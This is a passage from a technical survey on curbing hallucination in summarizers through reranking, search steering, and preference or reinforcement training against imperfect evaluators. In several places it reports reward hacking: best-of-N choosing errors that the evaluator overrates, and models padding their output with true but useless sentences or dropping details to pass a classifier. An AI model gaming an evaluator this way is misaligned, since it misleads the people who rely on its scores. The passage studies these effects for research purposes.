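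Most rerankers take the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random one that passed. This can do better than the formula, because a score carries more information than a pass. But it also makes rare errors more dangerous. Suppose half of a generator's outputs are consistent, and 1% contain an error that the evaluator scores above everything else. The chance that the pool contains such an error, which is then selected, is 4% with four candidates, 10% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Ten candidates already include a consistent one almost every time, so going from ten to a hundred adds many more errors and almost no benefit. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that control robots. As the pool grew, selection increasingly favored candidates with overestimated scores. Picking the winner at random,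 with better odds for higher scores, helped only modestly.

#### How far selection moves the output

Picking the best of n changes the distribution of outputs even though the generator's weights stay the same. The KL divergence introduced earlier can measure the change. Rank all possible outputs by score, and let u be the share that score no higher than a given output. For a single random sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is the factor by which selection multiplies an output's probability. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

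KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.40 for n = 10 and 3.62 for n = 100. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a generator has only two equally likely outputs, the distance cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, however large n is, because selection can at most make the generator always write the better one. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates. It requires independent samples, so it does not hold for beams, which beam search selects together for their high probability.

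The distance is useful for comparing selection with training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how a "gold" score, standing in for true quality, changes as a system optimizes an imperfect evaluator's score. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the finding, quality at first grows with the square root of the distance, then falls once the distance passes a threshold. The square root is 1.18 for ten samples and 1.90 for a hundred, so even before the threshold, a hundred samples bring only about 1.6 times the gain of ten. The gold score in the 2022 experiments came from another reward model, so the threshold for human judgments could be different.

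### Beam search or sampling

A good set of candidates for reranking contains many consistent texts that differ from one another. Beam search produces consistent texts more often than nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most probable ones. Wan and colleagues compared the two methods, limiting sampling to the top tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Human raters found 43.5% of the beam search summaries of XSum articles fully faithful, and 32.0% of the sampled ones. On CNN/DM, a collection of news articles whose summaries stay closer to the source, the figures were 98.0% and 81.5%. The generator was BART, a model with 406 million parameters, and the gap may well be smaller with a current model.

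Sampling produces more variety, and the value of that variety depends on the aim of the selection. One way to measure it is an oracle score, the score of the candidate a perfect selector would choose from the pool. In *SummaReranker*, Ravaut, Joty and Chen (2022) computed oracle ROUGE-1 for pools of 15 summaries of CNN/DM articles. It was 51.1 for beam search, 53.5 for nucleus sampling and 54.3 for diverse beam search, which penalizes groups of beams for repeating one another. The top beam alone scored 44.2.

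The decoding methods rank differently when summaries are scored on medical facts. *FactReranker* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) scored summaries of radiology reports by how well their medical entities and relations matched those in a reference summary. The best of ten beams scored 64.4, the best of ten diverse beams 63.4, and the best of ten samples 49.6, only slightly above the 46.0 of the top beam alone. This comparison is more relevant to reducing hallucination, although it too measures agreement with a reference rather than with the source.

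A better pool helps only if the evaluator can find the good candidates. Ravaut and colleagues expanded their pool from 30 candidates to 60 by adding sampled summaries to those from two kinds of beam search. The oracle score rose, but their reranker's ROUGE-1 fell from 47.2 to 47.0. They found that six to eight candidates were a good compromise between speed and quality.

#### A reranker trained on beams alone

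SummaReranker is a trained evaluator that reads an article with a candidate summary and predicts whether that candidate has the highest ROUGE score in its pool, so it learns to match reference summaries rather than to detect hallucination. Because generators write differently about articles they have trained on, Ravaut and colleagues split the training articles in half, trained a generator on each half, and had each generator write the reranker's training candidates for the other half.

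Reranking worked on CNN/DM but failed in one case on XSum. With the summarizer PEGASUS and a reranker trained only on beam-search candidates, average ROUGE fell by 3.6% to 3.8% relative to PEGASUS's top candidate. Training on a mixture of ordinary and diverse beams fixed the problem, and the reranker then improved ordinary beams by 1.3%. A likely reason for the failure is that ordinary beams are too similar to learn from. Fifteen XSum beams had on average only nine different ROUGE-1 scores, compared with twelve for diverse beams. But BART's beams were no more varied by this measure, and reranking them still helped, so similarity cannot be the whole explanation.

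Three people also compared 50 pairs of summaries per collection and chose the more faithful of each pair. On CNN/DM, they preferred the reranked summary 49% of the time and the original 32%. On XSum, where hallucination is far more common, they preferred the reranked summary 30% of the time and the original 28%, and the rest were ties. Reranking for ROUGE evidently did little to reduce hallucination on XSum.

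### The evaluator's score alone or combined

Adding the logarithm of the evaluator's score to the generator's log-probability put the well-supported candidate D last among the four Harwick summaries. A weight w on the evaluator changes this:

score(y) = log P(y | x) + w · log E(x, y)

Here E is the evaluator's score for output y and source x. At any weight w above about 1.2, D ranks second, behind B. Developers can tune w on the labeled candidates they collected to test the evaluator.

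The generator's score is still worth keeping as part of the ranking. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that outputs with low probability under the generator are more likely to score well because of the evaluator's errors. It proposes a form of best-of-n that penalizes such outputs, and proves that the method's performance does not decline as n grows. For summaries, the drawback is that the penalty also applies to long, informative outputs like D, which are improbable too.

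Another option is to combine several evaluators. Wan and colleagues did this because they found that ranking by a single metric often overfits that metric. They used four:

- FactCC, a classifier trained on artificially corrupted summaries.
- DAE, the dependency-arc evaluator of Goyal and Durrett, reported here as an error rate.
- BS-Fact, which measures how closely the summary's words match words in the source, using a language model's representations of them.
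- QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers that the summary and the source give.

The overfitting is plain in their results for XSum, where each ranker chose from the same ten beams.

| Ranked by | FactCC | DAE errors | BS-Fact | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 22.97 | 63.49 | 89.45 | 37.05 |
| FactCC | 41.93 | 63.47 | 89.44 | 37.01 |
| DAE | 23.27 | 50.82 | 89.54 | 37.28 |
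| BS-Fact | 22.10 | 56.33 | 90.15 | 37.98 |
| QuestEval | 23.07 | 60.35 | 89.61 | 41.17 |
| Composite | 40.11 | 51.48 | 89.79 | 40.10 |

Ranking by FactCC nearly doubled the FactCC score but left the other three scores unchanged. Selecting among ten candidates is therefore enough to overfit an evaluator, even without training. Ranking by BS-Fact generalized best, since it also lowered DAE errors by seven points.

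The composite is a linear regression fitted to human judgments of faithfulness, with each metric on a scale from 0 to 1:

composite = 0.29·FactCC − 0.29·DAE + 1.97·BS-Fact + 0.94·QuestEval − 1.91

On a separate set of human-labeled summaries, the composite's linear correlation with the labels for XSum was 0.31, compared with 0.20 for BS-Fact, the best single metric. Ranking by the composite also improved all four metrics in the table, but this is weak evidence of better summaries because the ranking optimized those metrics.

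Reranking raised the average composite score on XSum from 0.08 to 0.20. Based on the metrics' weights, FactCC contributed about 41% of that rise and BS-Fact only 6%. BS-Fact has a large weight, but its scores vary so little between candidates that it rarely affects which one is chosen. FactCC's linear correlation with the human labels on XSum was only 0.07. The metrics are ordered differently by rank correlation, with DAE first at 0.33 and FactCC at 0.19, so it is hard to tell which part of the rise reflects better summaries.

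### Reranking at the end or during the search

Reranking finished candidates cannot help if all of them contain an error. Applying the evaluator during the search can steer the generator away from an error before it writes one. Wan and colleagues did this with a method they call lookahead, which scores each possible next token by

f(yₜ) = log P(y₁…yₜ | x) + w · max h(y₁…yₜ₊ₗ, x)

The first term is the log-probability of the text up to and including the new token. To compute the second, the generator continues the text for l more tokens, here to the end of the summary, and h is the evaluator's score for the result. If the generator writes several continuations, the formula uses the highest score. At each step, Wan and colleagues tried only the five most probable tokens and generated one continuation for each, always choosing the most probable next token. Their evaluator was BS-Fact, and its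 score had a weight of 55 on XSum.

Candidates A and D in the Harwick example both begin "Harwick council will close the Mill Lane pool and". Suppose the generator gives this text a log-probability of −3.7 if the next word is "sell" and −4.9 if it is "decide", a difference of 1.2 in favor of "sell". Continuing with "sell" leads to A, which reports the sale as settled, and continuing with "decide" leads to D, which the article supports. If BS-Fact scores A at 0.89 and D at 0.92, the second term favors "decide" by 55 × 0.03 = 1.65. This is more than 1.2, so the search continues towards D.

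Completing the summary before scoring it matters because evaluators are designed to score finished text. When Wan and colleagues scored only the partial summary in a one-beam search on XSum, DAE errors fell from 65.4 to 64.1, whereas full lookahead reduced them to 60.5. But lookahead is slower than reranking. In one comparison, generating a summary took 3.0 seconds with lookahead and 0.77 seconds with reranking. This is one reason they later trained a generator on the selected summaries.

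### Metric gains and human ratings

Raters judged 200 summaries per method on each collection. Three raters judged each summary, and the majority vote decided the result. Other raters chose the most and least informative of five summaries for each article. A method's informativeness score is the percentage of times they chose its summary as the most informative minus the percentage of times they chose it as the least informative.

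| | FactCC | DAE errors | Fully faithful | Major error | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **XSum** | | | | | |
| Beam search | 22.97 | 63.49 | 43.5% | 44.5% | 1.8 |
| With reranking | 40.11 | 51.48 | 49.5% | 36.5% | 1.0 |
| With lookahead | 23.38 | 50.04 | 56.5% | 31.5% | 17.7 |
| **CNN/DM** | | | | | |
| Beam search | 84.23 | 3.30 | 98.0% | 0.0% | 8.5 |
| With reranking | 90.27 | 1.92 | 98.5% | 0.5% | −2.8 |
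| With lookahead | 86.10 | 1.68 | 98.5% | 0.0% | 31.0 |

On XSum, reranking raised FactCC by 17 points and human-judged faithfulness by six, or 12 summaries out of 200. If the two sets of ratings were independent, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The raters judged summaries of the same articles, so comparing the ratings article by article might be more sensitive. By the same calculation, a gain as large as lookahead's 13 points would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. In terms of the selection formula, reranking multiplied the odds of a faithful summary by about 1.3, compared with 4.5 in the example. This may be partly because ten beams for one article tend to repeat the same error.

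Selecting by FactCC score would also have favored the wrong method. Lookahead scored little better than ordinary beam search and far worse than reranking, but people rated it best. On CNN/DM, reranking raised the FactCC score by six points, but the raters had found something wrong with only four of the 200 original summaries, so most of that increase cannot have come from removing errors that people would notice.

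Reranking used the composite and lookahead used BS-Fact, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of steering the search. A fairer comparison is with reranking by BS-Fact alone, which left DAE errors at 56.3, against 50.0 for lookahead. This suggests that intervening earlier helps, but people did not rate the outputs of that version of reranking. They also did not rate the combination of lookahead and composite reranking, which had the fewest DAE errors, at 41.0.

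An evaluator can favor summaries that are safer because they contain less, so the informativeness ratings matter. Raters found Lookahead's summaries far more informative than those of the other methods on both collections, despite lower ROUGE-L than ordinary beam search. Reranking did not improve informativeness on XSum and reduced it on CNN/DM. But raters agreed much less about informativeness than about faithfulness. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.32 and 0.22 for informativeness on the two collections, compared with 0.57 and 0.63 for faithfulness.

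A summary can also become more faithful by copying more of its source. On XSum, lookahead raised faithfulness by a relative 30% and lowered MINT, a measure of rewording, by 7%. Wan and colleagues infer that the gain far outweighs the loss of rewording, but the two measures have different scales, so we can't tell from the percentages how much of the gain came from copying. In a more informative experiment, they made the lookahead score three parts BS-Fact to one part MINT, and the summaries regained some rewording but lost a little faithfulness. That would be unlikely if copying explained most of the improvement.

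### Entailment and other checks inside the search

An NLI classifier can take the place of BS-Fact. Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, completed each partial summary, computed the probability that the article entails the result, and mixed it with the generator's probability for the next token:

P_weighted = (1 − α)·P_token + α·P_entail

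Sridhar and Visser began reranking only once a summary had reached a minimum length, because very short beginnings tended to lead to the same completion. Four raters scored 50 summaries from XSum and CNN/DM for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 3.37 with ordinary beam search to 3.48 with reranking. On CNN/DM every automatic metric got worse, with FactCC falling from 0.35 to 0.22. Sridhar and Visser attribute this to the metrics, which they suspect favor copied text. That is plausible given FactCC's record, but a gain of 0.11 on 50 summaries is weak support for the method.

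Steering can also work without a learned evaluator. *Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) used eight hand-written checks, such as how confident the generator is in a word and whether it is attending to similar words in the source. If all the likely next words fail, the search backs up and tries another route, and it can end without producing a summary. Human raters judged 42.2% of the resulting XSum summaries fully consistent, up from 28.7%. But the method wrote summaries for only 211 of 282 articles, so the number of fully consistent summaries rose only from about 81 to 89. The number with some inconsistency fell from about 201 to 122, mostly because there were 71 fewer summaries. The method is useful where a missing summary does little harm, but the percentages alone make it look much better at writing consistent text than it is.

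More elaborate searches depend more on the evaluator, because one bad early score can eliminate every good continuation. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) compared tree search, which explores many branching partial solutions, with reranking and with repeated correction of a single solution. Tree search did consistently worse than the two simpler methods when the evaluator's accuracy was 80% or lower. Even a perfect evaluator did not always help, because it scored every early step zero until the search found a correct program, so the scores could not guide the search.

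Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting RAG*, applied tree search to answering questions from retrieved passages. Their system uses Monte Carlo tree search, which extends partial answers, scores them, and uses the scores to decide which branch to explore next. At each step a 7-billion-parameter generator either continues the answer or retrieves more passages. The reward for an answer of L sentences is

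R = (1/L) × Σₗ max (w_ent·P_ent + w_neu·P_neu + w_con·P_con), with the maximum over the retrieved snippets

P_ent, P_neu and P_con are the NLI classifier's probabilities that a snippet entails the sentence, is neutral towards it or contradicts it. The weight for contradiction is strongly negative. The formula is close to the sentence-maximum formula of Falke and colleagues, and taking the maximum creates a new weakness, because a neutral snippet can cancel the penalty for a contradiction. Suppose the weights are 1, −0.2 and −2, and an answer puts the Harwick vote on Thursday. The article's first sentence contradicts the answer and would give it about −2, but the sentence about roof repairs is neutral and gives it −0.2. The maximum is −0.2, so the penalty for the contradiction is not applied.

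On average across six sets of questions, adding the search to a standard system raised the share of citations that supported their claims from 52% to 82% and cut contradictions from 15% to 6%. However, the NLI model RoBERTa-large-mnli supplied both the reward and these measurements, so the search was directly optimizing the scores used to evaluate it. The share of answers that exactly matched the known answer, a more independent measure, rose from 25.8% to 31.2%. When the system already had better-chosen passages, the search raised this share only from 34.5% to 37.1%, but still raised supported citations from 58% to 85%.

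## Training the generator on the selected outputs

Training the generator on the selected outputs moves the computation for reranking into training, so the trained generator can produce a single output without reranking. With a fixed evaluator, developers can train the generator to imitate the highest-scoring output, to prefer that output to a lower-scoring one, or to raise the evaluator's score directly. Each method uses more of the evaluator's information than the one before, so the evaluator's errors also have more influence.

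### Imitating the winner

Imitation uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability that the generator gives the target text. For candidate B in the Harwick example, the loss is 4.6. The loss does not depend on the losing candidates or the margin by which B won. Developers generate and score the candidates once, then use ordinary fine-tuning.

One round of imitation optimizes only weakly against the evaluator, because the trained generator can at best reproduce the results of selection. If each selected output is the best of ten independent samples, the KL divergence from the original generator is at most 1.40. The effect compounds over further rounds. With perfect imitation, each of the ten candidates in the second round is as good as the best of ten from the original generator, so the best of them is equivalent to the best of 100 original samples. After five rounds, the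 selected output is equivalent to the best of 100,000, so errors that the evaluator scores very highly can be selected even if the original generator rarely makes them.

Real imitation is far from perfect, and Wan and colleagues also held it back deliberately by training on two targets at once:

L = −log P(reference | x) − λ · log P(selected summary | x)

They set λ to 1. In each round, they trained the new summarizer, called the student, starting from a version of BART that had not yet been trained to summarize.

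The reference term preserves qualities that the evaluator doesn't measure. The human-written references stay the same in every round while the selected summaries drift, so they keep the student close to human choices of content, length and phrasing. A student that fitted both targets perfectly would divide its probability between them in the ratio 1 to λ, so here half would still go to summaries like the references. On XSum, most references contain hallucinations, so the term also trains the student to hallucinate.

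#### Five rounds on XSum

All students below use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Lower is better for DAE errors, and higher is better for every other metric.

| | ROUGE-L | BS-Fact | FactCC | DAE errors | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, greedy | 36.16 | 89.28 | 23.53 | 65.35 | 36.51 |
| Original, reranked | 36.46 | 90.15 | 22.47 | 56.33 | 37.98 |
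| Round 1 | 36.59 | 89.80 | 23.52 | 58.78 | 37.46 |
| Round 2 | 35.95 | 90.16 | 23.14 | 54.01 | 38.10 |
| Round 3 | 35.09 | 90.48 | 22.77 | 50.66 | 38.86 |
| Round 4 | 34.32 | 90.81 | 24.49 | 47.83 | 39.64 |
| Round 5 | 33.60 | 91.11 | 25.52 | 45.85 | 40.39 |

The first student kept about three quarters of the reranker's improvement in DAE errors and took 0.47 seconds per summary instead of 0.77. From the second round on, the students beat the original reranker on all four faithfulness metrics. Lookahead, a better teacher, had brought DAE errors down to 52.5, but a student trained on its summaries reached only 58.0, hardly better than the first student in the table.

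The falling ROUGE-L may be harmless, given the hallucinations in XSum's references. Results from Roit and colleagues support this. Their largest model lost nearly as much ROUGE-L on XSum, from 37.6 to 34.8, while human raters judged about twice as many of its summaries to be supported. They also trained a model on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries. Reinforcement learning raised the share of its outputs that passed the classifier from 94% to 99%, and ROUGE-L stayed at 29.1. This is consistent with hallucinated references causing the loss on XSum, although a model with less to correct would also change less.

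The other reading is that the students learned to satisfy the metric used to select their training data. The main text gives the teacher the same name as the reranker that elsewhere uses the four-metric composite. But the appendix calls it the "BS-Fact Ranker", and its scores almost exactly match those for ranking by BS-Fact alone. Its FactCC score was 22, whereas the composite would have given about 40. So DAE and QuestEval were not used to select the summaries, which makes their improvement better evidence than it would be with the composite as teacher. They are still related to BS-Fact, since reranking by it improves both without any training.

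BS-Fact rose by 0.30 to 0.36 in every round after the first, with no sign of leveling off. The drop in DAE errors shrank from 4.8 points in round 2 to 2.0 in round 5, while ROUGE-L kept falling by 0.6 to 0.9 per round. DAE errors fell by 7.5 points for each point of ROUGE-L lost in round 2, but by only 2.8 in round 5. When a selector's score keeps rising while gains on another measure slow, that is an early sign of overfitting, but QuestEval's gains did not slow.

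Nobody rated the students' summaries, but the first two or three rounds probably reduced hallucination, since three related metrics improved while overlap fell only slightly. The evidence is too weak to tell whether the later rounds did too.

### Preferring the winner to a loser

The loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) compares how far the winner y⁺ and the loser y⁻ have each moved from the starting model π₀:

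m = [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π₀(y⁺ | x)] − [log π(y⁻ | x) − log π₀(y⁻ | x)]

L = −log σ(β·m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose B is the winner and A is the loser. Before training, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises B's log-probability from −4.6 to −4.1 and lowers A's from −4.1 to −7.1, then m is 0.5 + 3.0 = 3.5, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.53. The loss would be the same if B's log-probability fell to −5.1 and A's to −8.1. DPO can therefore reduce the loss while making both outputs less probable, as long as the loser's probability falls by a larger factor. The probability they lose goes to other outputs, which the evaluator may never have scored.

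Preference training can improve the generator more than imitation can, and beyond the quality of the selected outputs, because it also moves the generator away from the rejected ones. The two methods need similar amounts of computation. Developers can still generate and score every candidate in advance, though each step of preference training has to process two texts and compare the results with the starting model's.

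The clearest comparison comes from *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026), in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model summarized hospital stays from patient records. A fixed evaluator labeled each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the record. The researchers used this evaluator for imitation, DPO and reranking eight candidates, and tested the results on 120 prompts from 20 new patients. GPT-4o, which had no part in selection or training, served as a held-out evaluator.

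| | Contradicted claims, own evaluator | Contradicted claims, GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 10.7% | 11.6% | 12.0 |
| Imitating the winners | 10.1% | 10.0% | 12.8 |
| Reranking eight candidates | 3.4% | 8.3% | 14.4 |
| DPO | 1.9% | 6.4% | 14.6 |

Training the generator to imitate the winners helped very little. The student models of Wan and colleagues learned much more from their winners, perhaps because they trained on about 204,000 articles, compared with 1,513 winners here. DPO training used the same 1,513 winners, each paired with a loser, and the resulting model did better than reranking even though it writes only one summary per article.

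Contradicted claims fell by 82% when measured with the evaluator used for training, but by 45% when measured with GPT-4o. Part of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the training evaluator, and the rest seems real. In 100 blind assessments of 50 pairs of summaries, two researchers judged the DPO summary more faithful in 56 and the original in 18. They also preferred the DPO summary for keeping important information, by 47 to 20. The gain was much smaller on 1,000 patients from a later collection, where the share of claims that the record contradicted or did not address fell from 18.3% to 15.0%, as measured with GPT-4o.

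#### Building pairs from an unreliable evaluator

These results are surprising because the evaluator was poor at judging single claims. Only about 29% of the claims it flagged most confidently as contradicted were actually contradicted. The pairs were more reliable because Liu and colleagues compared whole summaries. The evaluator counted an average of 0.5 contradicted claims in the winners and 4.8 in the losers, a difference large enough that a few wrong flags would rarely reverse it.

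They scored each summary by

U = supported − 3 × contradicted − 0.5 × not addressed + 0.25 × min(claims, 12)

and subtracted penalties for repetition and for text about the summary itself. On the Harwick example, D has two supported claims and scores 2.5, B has one and scores 1.25, and A and C each have one supported claim and one that the article doesn't address, which gives them 1.0. Unlike the earlier ranking rules, this one puts the more informative D first. A pair also had to differ by at least 2 in score and by no more than six claims, so that a summary could not win just by saying much less.

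Ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, tested the evaluator's choices and the controls on length and repetition. With randomly chosen winners and losers, DPO left the rate of contradicted claims at 10.2% according to GPT-4o, so the benefit came from the evaluator's choices. Removing the controls produced pairs that differed more by the evaluator's count, but the trained generator did worse. GPT-4o found 8.6% of its claims contradicted instead of 7.4%, and its output had fewer supported claims and about five times as much repetition. Choosing the pairs with the largest difference in score is therefore a bad idea if those pairs also differ in other ways, such as length or repetition.

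Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, dealt with noise by keeping only the pairs on which two lightweight metrics agreed. One metric measures the similarity of sentences in the summary and source, and the other is based on NLI. They disagreed on 27% to 37% of the pairs. Ye and colleagues then trained four generators with DPO and evaluated them with AlignScore, which they had not used to select pairs. On XSum, the AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART, but only from 86.1 to 88.7 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. AlignScore is also based on entailment, so it may share some errors with the NLI metric.

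The agreement rule raised AlignScore in 11 of the 16 settings, compared with using both metrics and keeping every pair. The largest gain was for BART, from 78.5 to 86.6. The rule drops a third of the data, which slightly lowered scores in the other five settings.

The two outputs in each pair were very similar, for example the two most probable beams for the same article. They differed in few words, so training mostly targeted the words that made one output better. BART scored only 72.0 when each pair instead combined a beam with a random sample. But similar pairs need accurate labels. An older method always treats the top beam as the winner. With the greedy output as the loser, it lowered BART's score to 36.3, because the greedy output was often as good or better.

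The summaries' general quality fell after DPO. When prompted to weigh informativeness and readability as well as factuality, GPT-4o-mini preferred the summaries from before DPO in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by modest margins. Its stated reasons were that the earlier summaries contained more detail and that the trained generators had become more abstract. No human evaluators rated either set of summaries.

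### Correcting candidates before training on them

When every candidate contains an error, a corrected candidate can still be a good training example. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used this approach in FenCE, the system they present in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*.

They first trained the evaluator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on public collections of human-labeled claims. A larger Llama model wrote a critique explaining each label, and they kept an example only if the larger model's verdict matched the human label. They also used a search engine, Wikipedia and a knowledge graph to find more documents for the claims. The evaluator's balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 71.8% with the original labels alone, 73.7% with critiques added, and 74.7% with the extra documents as well.

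The generator's task was to write short biographies from memory. For each of 400 people, training went as follows:

1. The generator writes five biographies.
2. The evaluator checks each claim against retrieved documents and writes a critique.
3. For each claim that fails, the generator is asked, without documents, whether the claim is true. If it answers "unknown", it deletes the claim. Otherwise it corrects the claim using the critique.
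4. The evaluator scores the five originals and five revisions by their share of correct claims.
5. The generator imitates the top three, and then trains with DPO on pairs in which one of the top three beats a lower-scoring biography.

With ten biographies and three possible winners, each person yields up to 24 such pairs. Step 3 deletes unfamiliar facts because earlier research found that training a model to state facts it has barely learned can make it hallucinate more.

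| Llama 3 8B generator | Correct facts | Errors | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.8 | 17.2 | 51.0% |
| Imitating the best original | 21.2 | 16.5 | 56.3% |
| DPO, originals only | 20.1 | 12.9 | 60.9% |
| DPO, every error corrected | 20.0 | 11.1 | 64.4% |
| Full method | 20.4 | 10.8 | 65.4% |

Here too, imitation alone helped much less than preference training. Corrections added another 3.5 points, and deleting unfamiliar facts instead of correcting them added one more. The number of correct facts rose along with their share, so the generator wasn't only writing less. But it said less about obscure people and more often refused to write about them. For the older Llama 2 generator, the share of correct facts rose from 38.6% to 55.4%, with almost no change in their number.

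Each further pass of revision made the training biographies more accurate, but the accuracy of the generator's biographies of new people leveled off after the third pass. By then, the training biographies were better than any the generator could learn to write.

FenCE is less direct evidence about hallucination as defined here, because the generator never saw the documents used to check it. Instead, it learned which remembered facts were likely to be correct. A summarizer has the source, so the rule about unfamiliar facts matters less and every correction can come from the source. Xie and colleagues also tested with the same retrieval tools that they used in training, and without human ratings. However, the generator's score on TruthfulQA, a separate test of common misconceptions, rose from 58.9% to 67.1%, which makes it less likely that it had only adapted to those tools.

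### Rewarding the score itself

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the evaluator's scores as well as their order, and the generator keeps writing new outputs to be scored as it changes. Training therefore finds high-scoring outputs that the original generator would almost never have produced, whether they are good summaries or ones the evaluator scores too highly. Reinforcement learning may optimize the score more strongly than the other methods, so it is more important to keep the generator close to the starting model.

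The system that Roit and colleagues built in 2023 is now mainly of historical interest, but its human ratings are still unusually informative. An NLI classifier E judged each complete summary, and the reward was

r = (1 − α) · log E(x, y) + α · [log π₀(y | x) − log π(y | x)]

The second term is the KL penalty. If training reached the exact optimum, the new generator would be

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · E(x, y)^((1 − α)/α)

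With α = 0.2 the exponent is 4, and with α = 0.1 it is 9. Suppose a well-supported summary in the generator's own words scores 0.80 and a more literal one scores 0.99. At the optimum, the odds of producing the literal summary rather than the other are 2.3 times what they were originally with the stronger tether, and 6.8 times with the weaker one. Training can therefore change the generator's style even when a pass-or-fail filter would treat both summaries the same.

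The baselines for both settings were ordinary supervised training and a simple filter that used the same classifier to discard 40% of the XSum references before training. The three middle columns show human ratings, with margins of error of about five points.

| 11-billion-parameter T5 | Passes classifier | Supported | Main idea | Concise | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
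| Filtered references | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

Filtering improved the classifier's score by 11 points but the human rating by only four, which is within the margin of error. Reinforcement learning with the weaker tether improved both by about 30. Optimizing harder against the classifier thus brought a larger real improvement, and these runs did not reach the point where its score stops being a useful guide. The two reinforcement learning runs also used different sampling temperatures, which control how random the outputs are, so the tether may not explain the whole difference between them.

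The summaries became 18% shorter, and some of the improvement came from leaving things out. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict changed during training, nearly always from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them the summary had dropped a detail, such as a place or a reason, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader, such as "returned to Earth" for astronauts who had "landed in Florida". Raters were more likely to find the main idea in the shorter summaries, so the generator had kept what mattered most. But they were not asked how much else a summary covered, and they were asked to treat minor details as a fault when judging conciseness. That is reasonable for a one-sentence news summary, but in a summary of a hospital record the missing details could be the important ones.

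The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries much more, to about half the length of the references. Copying increased only slightly in the largest model.

Of the best model's 100 rated summaries, 39 still contained unsupported information. In 28 of these, the error was a small addition such as a name, number or job title. One summary correctly called a man an ambassador, but the article never mentioned his title. The classifier had accepted most of these summaries, possibly because the added facts were in its training data. Training against a fixed evaluator doesn't penalize errors that the evaluator accepts, so they will make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

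#### Rewarding each step

A single score for a whole output doesn't show which sentences earned it. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) used a consistency classifier, HHEM-2.1, to score every sentence in the reasoning of small models that answer questions about a given text. If the final answer is correct, each supported sentence gets +1 and each unsupported sentence gets −1. If the answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1. The models soon learned to collect rewards with true but useless sentences, so Nie and colleagues added penalties for repeating earlier content.

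When the classifier rejects a sentence, the system also keeps the supported text before it and generates a new continuation. Both versions share that beginning, so the difference in their rewards applies only to the text after it. The similar pairs that Ye and colleagues used work in the same way.

After training, a large model judged 79.8% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers faithful to the text, up from 66.2%. Without the new continuations, the share reached only 67.2%, so the rewards for single sentences had little effect by themselves. A stronger model improved only from 90.1% to 91.5%. Rewarding only correctness lowered the stronger model's share to 81.8%, so rewarding accuracy does not necessarily make a generator keep to its source.

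#### What the methods cost

Reported compute figures are only roughly comparable because the models and chips differ. One round of imitation took Wan and colleagues about 64 GPU-hours, including 24 for writing and ranking the training summaries. One reinforcement learning run took Roit and colleagues 17 hours on 64 chips (1,088 chip-hours), and they needed 24 runs to find good settings. Ye and colleagues tried reinforcement learning early on but abandoned it because it required a great deal of compute and smaller models often lost the ability to summarize. It has since become practical for small models. Nie and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model in 29 GPU-hours, compared with 36 for standard GRPO, because their penalties kept its outputs short.

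### Choices that affect every round

The right mixing ratio depends on how good the references are. The selected summaries make up half of the target when λ = 1 and three quarters when λ = 3. A low λ is justified when the references are reliable, and a higher one when they are like XSum's. Filtering the references first only partly helps. The classifier that Roit and colleagues used passed 60% of XSum's training references, but human raters found only 24% of a sample from the test set supported. If the training references are similar, at least three in five of those that passed still contain something unsupported. DPO and reinforcement learning need no references because they keep the generator close to the starting model instead, but this also helps preserve that model's hallucinations.

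Developers also have to decide what to do with sources for which no candidate passes. Taking the least bad one would train the generator on a known error, so the usual choice is to discard the source. Liu and colleagues discarded 30% of their prompts because no pair met their conditions. The more serious problem is hard sources for which something does pass. Consider again the mixed collection of easy sources (90% of candidates consistent) and hard ones (10%), with the same evaluator as before (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.2). With four candidates per source and a random passing one as the winner, the two possible rules work out like this:

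| Keep a source if | Easy sources kept | Hard sources kept | Winners with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one candidate passes | 99.9% | 72% | 29% |
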